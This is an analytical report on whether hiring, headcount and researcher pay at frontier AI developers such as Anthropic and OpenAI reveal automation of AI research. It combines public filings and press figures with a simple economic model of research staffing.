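# Hiring, staff numbers and researcher pay as evidence of automated AI research

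## What outsiders can see of an AI company's workforce

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and a few others. Some say that AI does a growing share of the work of building the next AI systems. Outsiders can rarely check this, because the work happens on the companies' own machines. But they can partly see which jobs a company advertises, how many staff it has, what it pays them and who leaves. If AI were taking over research at one of these companies, would its hiring show it?

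Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its prospectus for a stock market listing in October 2026. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports from it that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September, and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports from the same filing that headcount grew by about 170% over the year to 30 September. Anyone who expects automated coding to reduce staff numbers has to explain that growth. Perhaps writing code was never what limited research, or perhaps most of the new staff sell and support the product. Outsiders can't tell from total headcount whether either explanation is right.

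### What the words cover

AI R&D is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable or safer. It does not include selling those systems or building products on them. Research automation means AI systems doing parts of AI R&D that people did before, from writing code to running whole projects. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser definition that counts any use of AI that speeds up AI R&D. It deliberately does not distinguish AI that helps researchers from AI that replaces them. That is reasonable for the paper's purposes, but it means a company can automate a great deal in this sense and still keep all its researchers.

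Headcount is the number of people a company employs on a given day, while hiring is the number it takes on over a period. A company can halve its hiring and still grow, as long as more people join than leave. Hiring also changes sooner than headcount. According to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, from early 2025 the entry-level share of Anthropic's technical staff fell from 21% to 14%, while the entry-level share of its new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. The share of staff fell less because it still includes people who were hired in earlier years and stayed.

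It also matters which staff a figure covers. Total staff includes lawyers, recruiters and salespeople. Technical staff is narrower but still includes the engineers who build products and keep the servers running. The question here is about research staff, the people who do AI R&D. Suppose a hypothetical company with 1,000 employees, 200 of them researchers, hires 500 salespeople and lets its research group shrink to 150. Its headcount rises by 45% while its research staff falls by a quarter, and a newspaper that has only the total will report that the company is growing.

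### Scientists and engineers

Research staff do not all do the same work either. Toner and colleagues wrote a report on a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held in July 2025 with people from frontier developers, government, academia and civil society. Their report divides the work between two main jobs.

Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results, choose among competing ideas and decide how much computing power each project gets. Research engineers write the code for experiments, keep runs from crashing, find bugs, make the software more efficient, and build datasets and the simulated environments in which models train. The two jobs overlap in practice.

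AI has so far helped most with engineers' work, as researchers expected. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers, who disagreed widely about pace. Two thought that within five years AI agents would write code and run experiments from plain-language descriptions, which might cover half or more of their own work. Another called a productivity gain of 20 to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. But all eight expected automation over those five years to fall on implementation, such as coding and debugging, and not on forming hypotheses or analysing results. Eight people is a tiny sample, but the same pattern appeared at the workshop a year later. One participant, a successful machine learning researcher, said that on well-chosen tasks AI models did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. Another, at a frontier developer, was using internal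 AI tools to generate about a thousand training environments, far more than he could have built alone.

If automation affects staffing, the mix of jobs is the first place to look. Toner and colleagues give the example of a company that lays off entry-level research engineers while hiring research scientists, which may mean it expects AI to take over the engineers' work soon and the scientists' work later. They do not put much weight on this kind of evidence, though. Their table of fourteen possible indicators of research automation marks those that seem especially easy to collect or especially valuable, and employment patterns get neither mark. One problem, they warn, is that a company may sideline its researchers well before its hiring and firing change.

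Official statistics don't show how an AI company's staff are split between kinds of work. O\*NET, the US database that economists use to break jobs into tasks, describes about 1,000 occupations. The nearest one to a researcher at a frontier developer is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and the first task on its list is to "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe nearly anyone at a software company. The research institute Epoch AI made this criticism in June 2026 and drew up a finer list. Its *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) contains over sixty tasks, each rated from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement). Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are its staff's own judgement. No company reports its workforce by anything like these categories, so outsiders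 have to combine evidence from sources that exist for other purposes.

### The public sources

**Careers pages** list a company's current openings. They are free, and they give job titles and departments, so readers can try to separate research jobs from sales jobs. Epoch AI has counted postings at four AI companies in this way. But a posting shows only an intention to hire. One posting may lead to ten hires or none, and some stay up permanently to collect applications. The researchers companies most want often never see a posting, because a recruiter or future colleague approaches them directly. When a posting comes down, outsiders cannot tell whether the company filled the job or dropped it.

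Economists have used job postings to study AI's effect on hiring at scale. Hindustan Times' *Can AI replace junior workers?* describes work by Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger, two doctoral students at Harvard, who used AI to read 200 million postings. They compared 10,600 firms that had advertised for people to build generative AI into their operations with 274,000 firms that had not. Junior roles declined in both groups after 2023, but the decline over six quarters was 7.7% steeper at the firms adopting AI, mainly through slower hiring rather than layoffs. Senior hiring showed no such gap. Without the comparison group, the whole fall in junior roles might have looked like an effect of AI. Frontier developers can't be studied this way, because there are only about half a dozen, all of them use AI heavily, and nobody has a matching set that do not.

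**Datasets built from LinkedIn profiles** count people who name the company as their current employer. Data firms such as Revelio Labs collect profiles in bulk and sell the results. This is the only public source that follows individuals, so it can show where staff came from and who left for a competitor. The counts contain errors because people write their own profiles. Some don't update the page for months after leaving a job, contractors and advisers may name the company as their employer, and some researchers have no profile. Job titles are a worse problem for studying automated research, because OpenAI and Anthropic give many of their staff the same title, "member of technical staff", which doesn't show their seniority or whether they are scientists or engineers.

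**Company statements** can be the most direct evidence, because a company knows who does what, but it also chooses what to release. Toner and colleagues describe voluntary disclosures as patchy and offer three reasons: companies have little incentive to collect the information, some of it is commercially sensitive, and companies may share selectively to support a story that attracts investment. The last reason is especially relevant here, since a company that sells AI coding tools benefits from reports that its own engineers depend on them.

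Statements also tend to lack a denominator. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 about how AI was changing their work. They were about 7% of all staff, based on the headcount that a later company filing implies for the end of September. An outsider cannot work out from that total what share of the engineers and researchers were surveyed. Other statements give plans instead of counts. In Reuters' *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025), the company announces that it will triple its international workforce and expand its applied AI team fivefold to meet demand for Claude abroad. It gives no starting number for either, and this kind of growth reflects customer demand rather than research.

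**Press reports from unnamed insiders** supply much of what is publicly known about individual pay offers, internal hiring targets and sudden departures. A good reporter will have checked a figure with more than one person, but readers cannot check it themselves, and often cannot tell how recent a headcount is or whether it includes contractors. Insiders may also have an interest in getting a large number published, for example if they are recruiting for one company or negotiating with another.

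**Company accounts** are the most reliable source but also the slowest. Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, publish headcounts every quarter, but only for the whole group, so AI researchers are counted together with people who work on advertising, apps and cloud services. British law requires companies to state their average number of employees over the year, and private companies have nine months after the year ends to file. Google DeepMind's British company reports under these rules. The average understates the year-end size of a fast-growing company. A company that grew steadily from 1,960 to 5,300 employees in a year would report about 3,630, nearly a third below its size on the last day.

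Those two numbers are roughly Anthropic's. As a private American company, it published no accounts until 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator. The public version came on 26 October, and Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 17 November. A company is legally liable for material misstatements in such a filing, so its figures are better evidence than a round number in a news story. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds a headcount of about 5,300 on page 228, but that figure does not distinguish researchers from salespeople.

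**US visa filings** give actual salaries for particular jobs, which few other sources do. An employer that wants to hire a skilled worker on an H-1B visa must first file an application with the Department of Labor stating the job title, place of work and wage, and the department publishes the data. The filings leave out workers who don't need the visa, so a company that starts recruiting more Americans will seem to be hiring less. They are also a poor count of hires, because one application may cover several positions, a transfer to another city may require a new application, and some applications never lead to a hire.

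California, New York and several other states require **pay ranges on job postings**. The ranges cover every advertised job, whatever the applicant's nationality, and let an outsider compare what a company offers engineers with what it offers scientists. But they can be wide, and they show what the employer expects to pay, not what the person hired gets.

A larger flaw in both pay sources is that they omit shares. IBTimes UK reports that on 30 June 2026 Anthropic had $23.7 billion of expense still to record for restricted stock units, which are shares that employees receive over time, and expected to record it over about 2.1 years on average. Divided among the 5,300 staff of September, that is about $4.5 million each. This is an accounting figure and an average, and the filing does not show how the shares are spread across the workforce. Even so, base salary is a small part of what the company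 pays, and companies could compete for researchers entirely through shares without changing their published pay ranges.

### Two headcounts for Anthropic

Sources can disagree even on how many people a company employs. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 3 December 2025) describes Anthropic as a startup with 3,000 employees but gives no source. The later filing suggests a lower number. If 5,300 people in September 2026 were about 170% more than a year before, Anthropic had about 1,960 on 30 September 2025. Mint's revenue figures roughly agree with that growth rate. Revenue grew about thirteenfold while revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million, which means headcount grew about 2.8-fold.

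Anthropic was growing quickly during the nine weeks between the two dates, so some of the gap is real. But steady growth through the year would have brought the company to between 2,300 and 2,550 people by 3 December. The other 450 to 700 might reflect a burst of hiring that autumn. They might equally be contractors, people who had accepted offers but not yet started, or the result of rounding up, and no public information shows which.

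Anthropic's growth rate depends on which of the two starting numbers is used. Its workforce grew by 170% in a year from the filing's own baseline, but by 77% in ten months, or about 100% a year, from Shibu's 3,000. An analyst who compared the two rates without noticing that their baselines come from different sources would think hiring had slowed sharply at the company that reports the most automated coding, and might well attribute the slowdown to AI.

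## Why automating research can raise or lower the number of researchers

If Anthropic published an exact count of its research staff every month, that would end the confusion over baselines, but an outsider still wouldn't know whether automation should raise or lower the count. AI that halves the human work in a research project lets a company do the same research with half the people. It also makes each project cheaper, so the company may want to do a lot more research.

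The economist Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs*, describes a firm with ten workers who each make one calculator a day. If each worker becomes able to make ten, and customers still want only ten a day in total, the firm fires nine people. If calculators get cheaper as a result and orders rise above a hundred a day, the firm has to hire. The effect on staff numbers is harder to predict in AI research because research also uses a great deal of compute, and a tool that saves researchers' time doesn't reduce the compute bill.

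### The staffing condition

Say that each research project takes h hours of researchers' time plus a fixed amount of compute. Its full cost is the pay for those hours plus the compute bill. The company runs Q projects a year, and Q rises by e% when the full cost of a project falls by 1%. The number e is the demand elasticity. The research staff the company needs, measured in hours of work, is

L = h × Q

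Now let AI cut h by 1%. If Q stayed the same, L would fall by 1% too. But the project has become cheaper, by an amount that depends on the labour share, s, which is the part of its cost that goes to people. If people make up 40% of the cost, then 1% fewer hours makes the project 0.4% cheaper. In general the cost falls by s%, so Q rises by e × s%. For each 1% cut in h, then,

percentage change in L = (e × s) − 1

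Automation therefore adds research staff only if e times the labour share is greater than 1. If e is 2, labour has to make up more than half the cost of a project for staff to grow. If e is below 1, automation always reduces staff, because the labour share can't exceed 100%.

Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*, derived the same condition for an industry whose only cost is labour, so that s is 1 and employment grows whenever e is above 1. He used it to explain why jobs in cotton, steel and car making grew for decades while machines took over more of the work. Output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly 30-fold during the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold, which implies about three times as much labour.

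Bessen could estimate e because cloth has a market price and there are records of how much people bought. Research inside a frontier developer has no market price, and outsiders don't know how many projects the company runs. They can only reason about what e depends on, mainly how many worthwhile projects the company now skips because they cost too much.

People who follow the field disagree about how much progress additional research would bring. The policy analyst Dean Ball describes a range of possibilities in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*. In his most optimistic case, there is a vast stock of undiscovered improvements, and ten times as many researchers bring ten times the yearly gain in efficiency. In a more pessimistic case, automated researchers raise the yearly gain by only a fifth, because human researchers were already finding most of the available improvements.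 Ball doesn't discuss elasticities, but a company would respond to cheaper research by buying far more of it in the first case and not in the second.

### The same automation with three outcomes

Take a project that needs 100 researcher-hours, and let AI cut that to 45. Set e at 2, which is only an illustration.

If people are the only cost, each project now costs 45% of what it did. The company runs (1/0.45)² ≈ 4.9 times as many projects, each needing 45% of the old hours, so its research staff grows to 2.2 times its former size.

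Suppose instead that compute at first costs as much as people. Counted in researcher-hours, the full cost of a project falls from 200 to 145, a drop of 27.5%. The company runs 1.9 times as many projects, but its staff falls to 86% of the old level. The AI's ability and the company's response to cost are the same as in the previous example, and only the size of the compute bill differs.

If the research budget also grows, so that the company runs twice as many projects at any given cost, staff rises 1.7-fold (2 × 0.86). Staff would have doubled without automation, but because it still grew, automation can appear to have had no effect on jobs. An outsider could measure the 14% shortfall only by knowing how large the company would have become if AI had not improved, which nobody can observe. A doubling is also modest compared with the growth in Anthropic's revenue, though a company need not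 spend new revenue on research.

Even without automation, we should not assume that the number of researchers would stay constant. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that steady progress in traditional industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, has required ever more research effort as ideas became harder to find. If AI research is similar, a company would need more researchers every year just to keep up its pace.

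### Why staff can rise first and fall later

The labour share, s, falls as automation proceeds, because each hour of work that AI takes over reduces spending on people while the compute bill stays the same. So e × s also falls, and if it starts above 1 at a company, it will eventually drop below 1.

The table shows a company that at first spends four times as much on people as on compute, again with e = 2. The last two columns are multiples of the starting level.

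| Researcher-hours per project | Labour share | Projects run | Research staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 1 | 1 |
| 45 | 64% | 3.2 | 1.43 |
| 25 | 50% | 6.3 | 1.56 |
| 10 | 29% | 12.8 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 17% | 17.4 | 0.87 |

Staff peaks when the labour share reaches 1/e, here one half. A company that already spends as much on compute as on people starts at that peak, which is why its staff fell in the earlier example. Staff returns to its original level when a project needs about 6 hours of human work, by which time AI does 94% of the work people originally did. Comparing only the first and last headcounts would therefore show no sign of the automation.

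Economists find a similar curve for pay in models of the whole economy. In the model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), automation at first benefits workers almost exclusively. As machines take over more tasks, total wages peak and then fall, even though output keeps rising. The model covers capital in general and total wages, so it isn't evidence about staff numbers at AI companies, but it is another case in which early growth is a poor guide to the effects of further automation.

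### Dropping the assumptions

The arithmetic so far assumes that each project uses a fixed amount of compute at a fixed price, that e is constant, and that AI agents cost nothing to run. All of these assumptions are false to some degree, and each affects the answer.

If the compute for a project becomes 50% cheaper while the cost of researchers' hours falls from 100 to 45, the full cost drops from 200 to 95 and staff doubles. If the cost of compute stayed at 100, staff would fall by 14%. But agents that write code quickly also give researchers more experiments to run, which can increase the compute used per project. If that raises the cost of compute from 100 to 155, it cancels the whole saving, so the company runs no more projects than before and staff falls to 45% of its old level.

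A shortage of chips has the same effect. If a company can't get more compute at any price this year, it can't run more projects, however little human time they need. Cunningham and colleagues list experimental compute among the possible bottlenecks in AI research. This bottleneck is less severe if researchers, human or artificial, can make up for a lack of compute by choosing better experiments, but evidence on how well people and compute can replace each other is limited.

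Bessen's estimates for American industries show that the elasticity e fell greatly over time. It went from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. He attributes the fall to people putting a good to its most valuable uses first. When cloth is expensive, people go without most of the uses they would like to make of it, so a price cut brings in many new ones. A further cut brings in few once everyone has enough clothes and curtains.

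A research group could run out of good experiments in the same way, which would be a second reason for its staff numbers to peak and then decline. But each new AI system raises new questions, and Bessen notes that past predictions of technological unemployment consistently missed major new uses. The historical declines also took most of a century or longer, so they are weak evidence of how e would change over a few years.

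**Free agents.** Agents run on compute, and someone has to pay for it. If an agent costs half as much as the human hours it replaces, each hour removed saves only half an hour's pay. The condition for staff to grow becomes

e × labour share × share of the pay saved > 1

In the earlier example, where the company's only cost was people, staff rose to 2.2 times its original level when agents were free. If agents instead cost half as much as people, a project costs 72.5, compared with 45 when agents are free, and staff falls to 86% of its original level.

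If agents cost as much as the people they replace, the company saves nothing, and each hour of work that moves to an agent is an hour less for staff. Cunningham and colleagues call research "automatable" at this point, when AI can make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at an equal cost. They add that automatable research might not be automated, since slow adoption or regulation may keep people in their jobs. At equal cost a company also has little financial reason to switch, so its staffing could stay flat for some time after AI became able to do the work.

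The model also holds researchers' pay constant and treats hours of work as equivalent to the number of researchers. Where good researchers are scarce, extra demand for them may raise their pay more than their number. Gans observes in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that AI can lengthen the working day as well as shorten it, so the amount of human work can change while the payroll does not.

Even with all the corrections, using the condition requires knowing the labour share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues count the split of that spending between people, compute and data among the biggest unknowns.

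### The bottleneck argument

So far this section has counted every hour of research equally, whatever the researcher does in it. But the tasks in a research job depend on one another. An experiment is worthless if the hypothesis was silly or a bug ruined the results, however well the researcher did everything else.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model this in *O-Ring Automation*. The name comes from a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, who took it from the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A job consists of n tasks, and the worker's output is the quality of every task multiplied together, so one bad task spoils the whole. The worker has a fixed number of hours to divide among the tasks. A firm can have machines do some tasks at a given quality, and the worker then spends the freed time on the remaining tasks.

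Imas works through the version in which the quality of a task is proportional to the time the worker spends on it. Apply that to a researcher with four equally demanding tasks: choosing a hypothesis, writing the code, running the experiment and interpreting the result. AI takes over the code and the running, and does both exactly as well as she did. She now has twice as long for the other two tasks and does each of them twice as well, so her output rises fourfold. Suppose the AI were only half as good as she was at its two tasks. Her output would be the same as before, because ½ × ½ × 2 × 2 = 1. More generally, if machines take over k of the n tasks and r is their quality relative to the worker's old quality, output rises when

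rᵏ × (n/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ > 1

The fourfold gain depends heavily on the assumption about time. Someone who thinks about a hypothesis for two weeks instead of one will probably not make it twice as good. With diminishing returns to time, the gain shrinks but need not disappear. The model also leaves out constraints such as experimental compute, which could prevent the researcher from testing her better hypotheses.

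Gans and Goldfarb conclude that partial automation can raise workers' pay, because the tasks that still need people become more valuable. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose fourteen metrics that companies and outsiders could track, including the number of AI researchers, and they treat a fall in that number as a sign of automation. But they cite Gans and Goldfarb's result on pay when they warn that headcount could stay high or even increase as long as activities that need people, such as setting the direction of research, slow down the rest.

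A researcher who becomes four times as productive is worth more to the company, but the company might want more such researchers or might need only a quarter as many. Imas and Gans both say the effect on employment depends on demand. The bottleneck argument alone is therefore a reason to expect higher pay, but it doesn't show whether the number of researchers will rise or fall.

Growing demand can add jobs only while some tasks still need people. Bessen says that once machines replace people completely, demand no longer matters, because nobody wants the human labour at any price. He thought such cases were rare. Of the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census, he found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. But frontier developers are trying to automate whole research projects, and they can target whatever is slowing them down. *Four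 views of AI automation* argues that an AI company knows its own bottlenecks, can record what its researchers do, and can train models to do it. Cotton mills had no comparable way to use their weavers' work to improve their looms.

The end of a bottleneck could also come suddenly. Gans and Goldfarb find that firms may have to adopt automation in bundles, even when the technology improves smoothly. Imas illustrates one reason with a hypothetical $10 million investment that automates one task. The firm must keep paying the worker if 19 other tasks in the job still need a person, but it saves the whole salary if this is the last task, which gives it much more reason to invest. A reader commenting on Imas's post concludes that workers in such jobs will become more and more valuable until they suddenly stop being valuable. A company's research staff could therefore grow until the year it starts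 to shrink. Pay might not give a clear warning either, since Gans expects it to become less predictable once full automation is credible, because the worker contributes more but the firm has a better alternative.

### Which roles should shrink first

Total research staff can rise or fall, but the mix of roles is easier to predict. In the earlier project, 75 of the 100 hours might be implementation (writing code, building datasets, keeping runs going) and the other 25 choosing what to try and judging the results. If AI cuts implementation to 20 hours and the other 25 stay the same, the total is again 45 hours. With e still at 2, staff changes as follows.

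| | Before | People are the only cost | Compute at first costs as much as people | The same, with a doubled budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation | 75 | 99 | 38 | 76 |
| Choosing and judging | 25 | 123 | 48 | 95 |
| Total | 100 | 222 | 86 | 171 |
| Implementation as share of total | 75% | 44% | 44% | 44% |

The ratio in the bottom row is the same in all three cases because cheaper projects and bigger budgets multiply both groups equally. For an outsider, this is an advantage over total headcount, which depends on the unknown elasticity and on how much money the company has raised. In the doubled-budget case, the number of implementers barely changes, so the automation is visible only when they are compared with the other group.

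Implementation is automated first, as Owen's interviewees expected. In early 2026, Ball judged that models were arguably better than many human researchers at coding, less reliable at running experiments over several days, and often hopeless at coming up with interesting hypotheses and research agendas. If automation follows that order, the number of staff who write code and prepare data should fall first, followed by the number who run and monitor experiments. Ball would put the people who allocate compute near the very end, because their work involves settling disagreements and a good deal of office politics. Chan and colleagues suggest that human work may also shift towards checking that experiments have been designed and run correctly, which would add to the work of judging research.

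The ordering is a forecast based on what models could do at one moment, and choosing between research ideas may be easier to automate than it appears. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment from 2025 in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

Junior jobs are more exposed to automation than the table suggests. Companies often have early-career staff implement the ideas that senior researchers choose. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that a firm can keep a top job intact while eliminating the less expert job that used to include the automated task. For example, a scientist gives an experiment to an agent instead of a junior engineer, and when the engineer leaves, the company doesn't hire a replacement.

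Automation could also increase the number of people entering AI research. Gans describes work by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson suggesting that when machines take over the expert part of a job, more people can do the rest, so employment may rise while wages fall. If a lack of programming skill keeps some good scientists out of AI research, coding agents could let them in.

Staff lists are also hard to compare with the table, because they group people by job title and the table groups work by type. An engineer who used to write code and now mostly reviews what agents write has moved from the first row to the second without changing her job title. At a company that calls everyone a "member of technical staff", the mix of work could change completely without any change in job titles.

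### When agents outnumber staff

Ball also predicts that within a year or two the effective workforce of each frontier developer will grow from a few thousand to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands. Nearly all of the additions would be AI agents. Suppose a company has 3,000 researchers and runs 100,000 agents that each do about as much as a person. Doubling the human staff or firing all of them would change the company's research effort by only about 3%. An outsider could therefore learn almost nothing from headcount about how much research the company was doing.

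That calculation assumes that agents and people are interchangeable, but they aren't if the bottleneck argument is correct. If 100,000 agents depend on 3,000 people for ideas and judgement, losing those people could stop most of the useful work. Ball himself imagines something closer to this, in which a brilliant researcher has a large team of automated juniors who test her ideas in many variations. Headcount would then still matter as a measure of how much human direction the company can supply. But it would no longer measure research effort, because the amount of research per person depends on how many agents each one can usefully direct.

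The number of agents is a poor substitute for staff numbers. A company can start a thousand copies of a model for ten minutes, then shut them down, and one fast agent may do more work than several slow ones. Agent hours, which Anthropic has compared with its employees' working hours, account for how long the agents ran but not for how much of their output anyone used.

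## OpenAI's total staff: slower hiring announced, then a plan to nearly double

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gave two opposite signals about its staffing within eight weeks in early 2026. In late January, chief executive Sam Altman told a livestreamed town hall that the company would "dramatically slow down" its growth because AI would let fewer people do more. Tangermann's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Is Slashing Its Hiring Pace* quotes him as not wanting to "hire super aggressively", discover that AI could suddenly do a lot of the work, and then have a "very uncomfortable conversation" with people the company no longer needed. Altman said OpenAI would "hire more slowly but keep hiring".

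On 21 March the Financial Times, citing two people with knowledge of the plan, reported that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of the year. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*, Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Altman's public statement was only an intention, and the March plan's precise numbers come from unnamed insiders. Headcounts from before and after give some idea of which the company followed.

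### What the headcounts show

OpenAI may not publish an exact staff count until it releases its prospectus. The company confidentially filed for a stock market listing in June 2026, according to Sacra's *OpenAI*, but Altman later ruled out a listing that year.

Until then there are only estimates. The news site The Information includes a round staff total on its chart of OpenAI's leaders, which it updates every few months. The editions used here are from November (Palazzolo and Muppidi, 2025, *OpenAI*), January (Palazzolo and Muppidi, 2026), March (Palazzolo, Muppidi and Gardizy, 2026) and July (Palazzolo, 2026). TrueUp, which tracks technology companies, takes its July estimate from the data provider Workforce.ai. SQ Magazine's *How Many People Work At OpenAI?* collects older figures, and Revelio Labs' *How many employees does OpenAI Foundation have?* gives by far the highest estimate.

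| Date | Staff | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 770 | SQ Magazine |
| September 2024 | 3,531 | SQ Magazine |
| July 2025 | 2,659 or 6,400 | SQ Magazine |
| 26 November 2025 | more than 3,000 | Palazzolo and Muppidi |
| 22 January 2026 | roughly 4,000 | Palazzolo and Muppidi |
| 26 March 2026 | roughly 4,500 | Palazzolo and colleagues |
| June 2026 | 6,000 | TrueUp |
| June 2026 | 10,021 | Revelio Labs |
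| 16 July 2026 | roughly 4,500 | Palazzolo |
| July 2026 | 7,000 | TrueUp |

These figures can't all be right, because OpenAI was growing fast and would not have shrunk from 3,531 people in September 2024 to 2,659 the following July. The Information's July figure is probably a repeat of the March figure. Revelio Labs lists the workforce under OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, and classes it as a financial services business, so its count may include people who don't work at OpenAI. It also gives 2,811 employees for 2023, more than three times SQ Magazine's figure for that November.

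Leaving out the doubtful figures, staff grew from 770 in November 2023 to at least 3,000 two years later, or about 97% a year. Going from 4,000 in January 2026 to 8,000 in December would double staff in a little over eleven months. The March plan therefore continued the earlier percentage growth, but it meant adding about 4,000 people in 2026, compared with an average of about 1,100 a year before.

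If Altman had halved the percentage growth rate, OpenAI would have ended 2026 with about 6,000 people, a number TrueUp's estimate reached in June. He might have slowed hiring for a few weeks before the plan became public, but the data are too coarse to tell. The Information's figure rose by 500 between January and March, or about eight people a day. If The Information rounds to the nearest 500, the true increase could be between almost nothing and almost 1,000.

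Jacobs put the planned pace at about a dozen hires a day in *OpenAI plans to double its workforce as it pivots to enterprise AI*. Adding 3,500 people over the 285 days left in the year is 12.3 a day, including weekends. That doesn't include replacements for people who quit, so OpenAI would have needed to hire faster or buy companies. Acquisitions add staff without a job posting. Charlie Marsh, for example, joined after OpenAI announced that it would acquire his startup, Astral.

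The two statements conflict, unless Altman meant that hiring would be slower than in an internal plan that outsiders never saw. The second half of his promise held up better, since Business Today's *OpenAI has over 800 job openings* shows the company still recruiting widely at the end of November.

### Why Altman might have wanted to slow down

Altman attributed the slower hiring to automation because he worried about hiring people whom AI would later make unnecessary. A company could act on that worry before AI had replaced any of its staff or automated any research jobs. His remark was about the whole company, including recruiters and salespeople as well as researchers. OpenAI also sells tools that are supposed to let businesses do more with fewer people, so he had a commercial reason to say it would do the same.

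Tangermann suspects that OpenAI slowed hiring because it was short of money. It was losing billions of dollars a quarter and planned to spend well over $1 trillion on data centres in the coming years. That same month it announced ads in ChatGPT, although Altman had called ads a "last resort" in 2024. By the time of the March report, investors including SoftBank had joined a $110 billion funding round. The timing fits Tangermann's explanation quite well, since a company that had slowed hiring for lack of cash could be expected to speed up again after raising more.

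On the other hand, slower hiring would not have saved much compared with what OpenAI spends on compute. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the UK arm's accounts show total staff costs of £258 million for an average of 110 people, mostly salaries and share awards. At that rate, 3,500 new employees would cost about £8 billion (over $10 billion) a year. That is surely too high for a workforce with many salespeople, and share awards don't use up cash as salaries do. Even so, it is only about a fifth of the average yearly cash shortfall that OpenAI reportedly projected for 2026 to 2030, which Sacra puts at $278 billion in total.

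Of the three explanations, the wish to avoid later layoffs is closest to what Altman said, and it is compatible with the other two. If money is tight and a company doesn't know how many people it will need in two years, hiring more slowly is a precaution with little downside. The company only has to think automation is likely enough to plan for.

### What the March plan was for

Most accounts of the March plan focus on customers. Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) links the new jobs to a push to sell AI products to businesses. The plan included specialists in "technical ambassadorship", who would work inside customers' organisations to help them adopt and adapt OpenAI's tools. These are go-to-market roles, which include both sales jobs and jobs helping customers use a product. OpenAI expected business customers to provide about half of its revenue by the end of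 2026, up from roughly 40% in March.

Later hiring is consistent with this. In October, *OpenAI poaches another SpaceX sales lead for cybersecurity business* (Arroyo, 2026) described the latest in a string of hires from Elon Musk's AI companies. Several of those hires were in sales, but others came from a team that worked on compute.

Competition with Anthropic explains the timing of the push. Among more than 50,000 customers of Ramp, a payments company, businesses buying AI for the first time were choosing Anthropic three times as often as OpenAI, a sharp reversal from a year earlier. An OpenAI spokesman called it "insane" to derive market share from Ramp's card data, since large clients don't pay for multimillion-dollar contracts by credit card. That is a fair objection to using the data for the whole market, but it doesn't show that OpenAI was winning the large contracts, and its managers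 behaved as if they were worried. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, told staff to give up "side quests" and concentrate on coding and business users.

Accounts differ on which rival prompted the internal emergency that Altman declared at OpenAI in late 2025. Entrepreneur's *Sam Altman Issued a ‘Code Red’* attributes it to Anthropic's success with businesses, while The Indian Express attributes it to Google's Gemini 3 model. Either way, a company can need more staff because a rival is taking its customers, whether or not its research is being automated.

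The share of the growth that was in research is unknown. The Financial Times reported that most of the new staff would go into product development, engineering, research and sales, but gave no breakdown. Its description would fit either 200 new researchers or 1,500. OpenAI's job postings from the same month roughly show the mix of open roles, but not how many people it hired into each.

### Can a company that keeps hiring expect automation?

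Futurism suggested that OpenAI's plan to nearly double its workforce, if confirmed, "could be a striking counterpoint" to the idea that companies no longer need human staff. The remark is about companies in general. Applied to research, the argument would be that a company that keeps hiring researchers cannot believe AI will soon do their jobs.

According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, Altman set targets in October 2025 of an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable automated AI researcher by March 2028. The second target was two years away when the hiring plan became public. Someone who joined in December 2026 would have about fifteen months before that deadline, and would spend some of that time learning how the company works.

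This is a strong argument. Researchers are expensive, and OpenAI could spend the money on chips instead. Its managers know more than any outsider about what its unreleased models can do. If they expected those models to take over research by 2028, they would have little reason to pay for people who would be useful for little more than a year. A public target costs nothing to announce and may help to raise money, whereas hiring costs a great deal, so hiring should be better evidence of what the managers believe. Altman can't easily dismiss this reasoning, because he used it himself in January when he said that the prospect of AI doing more of the work was a reason to hire less.

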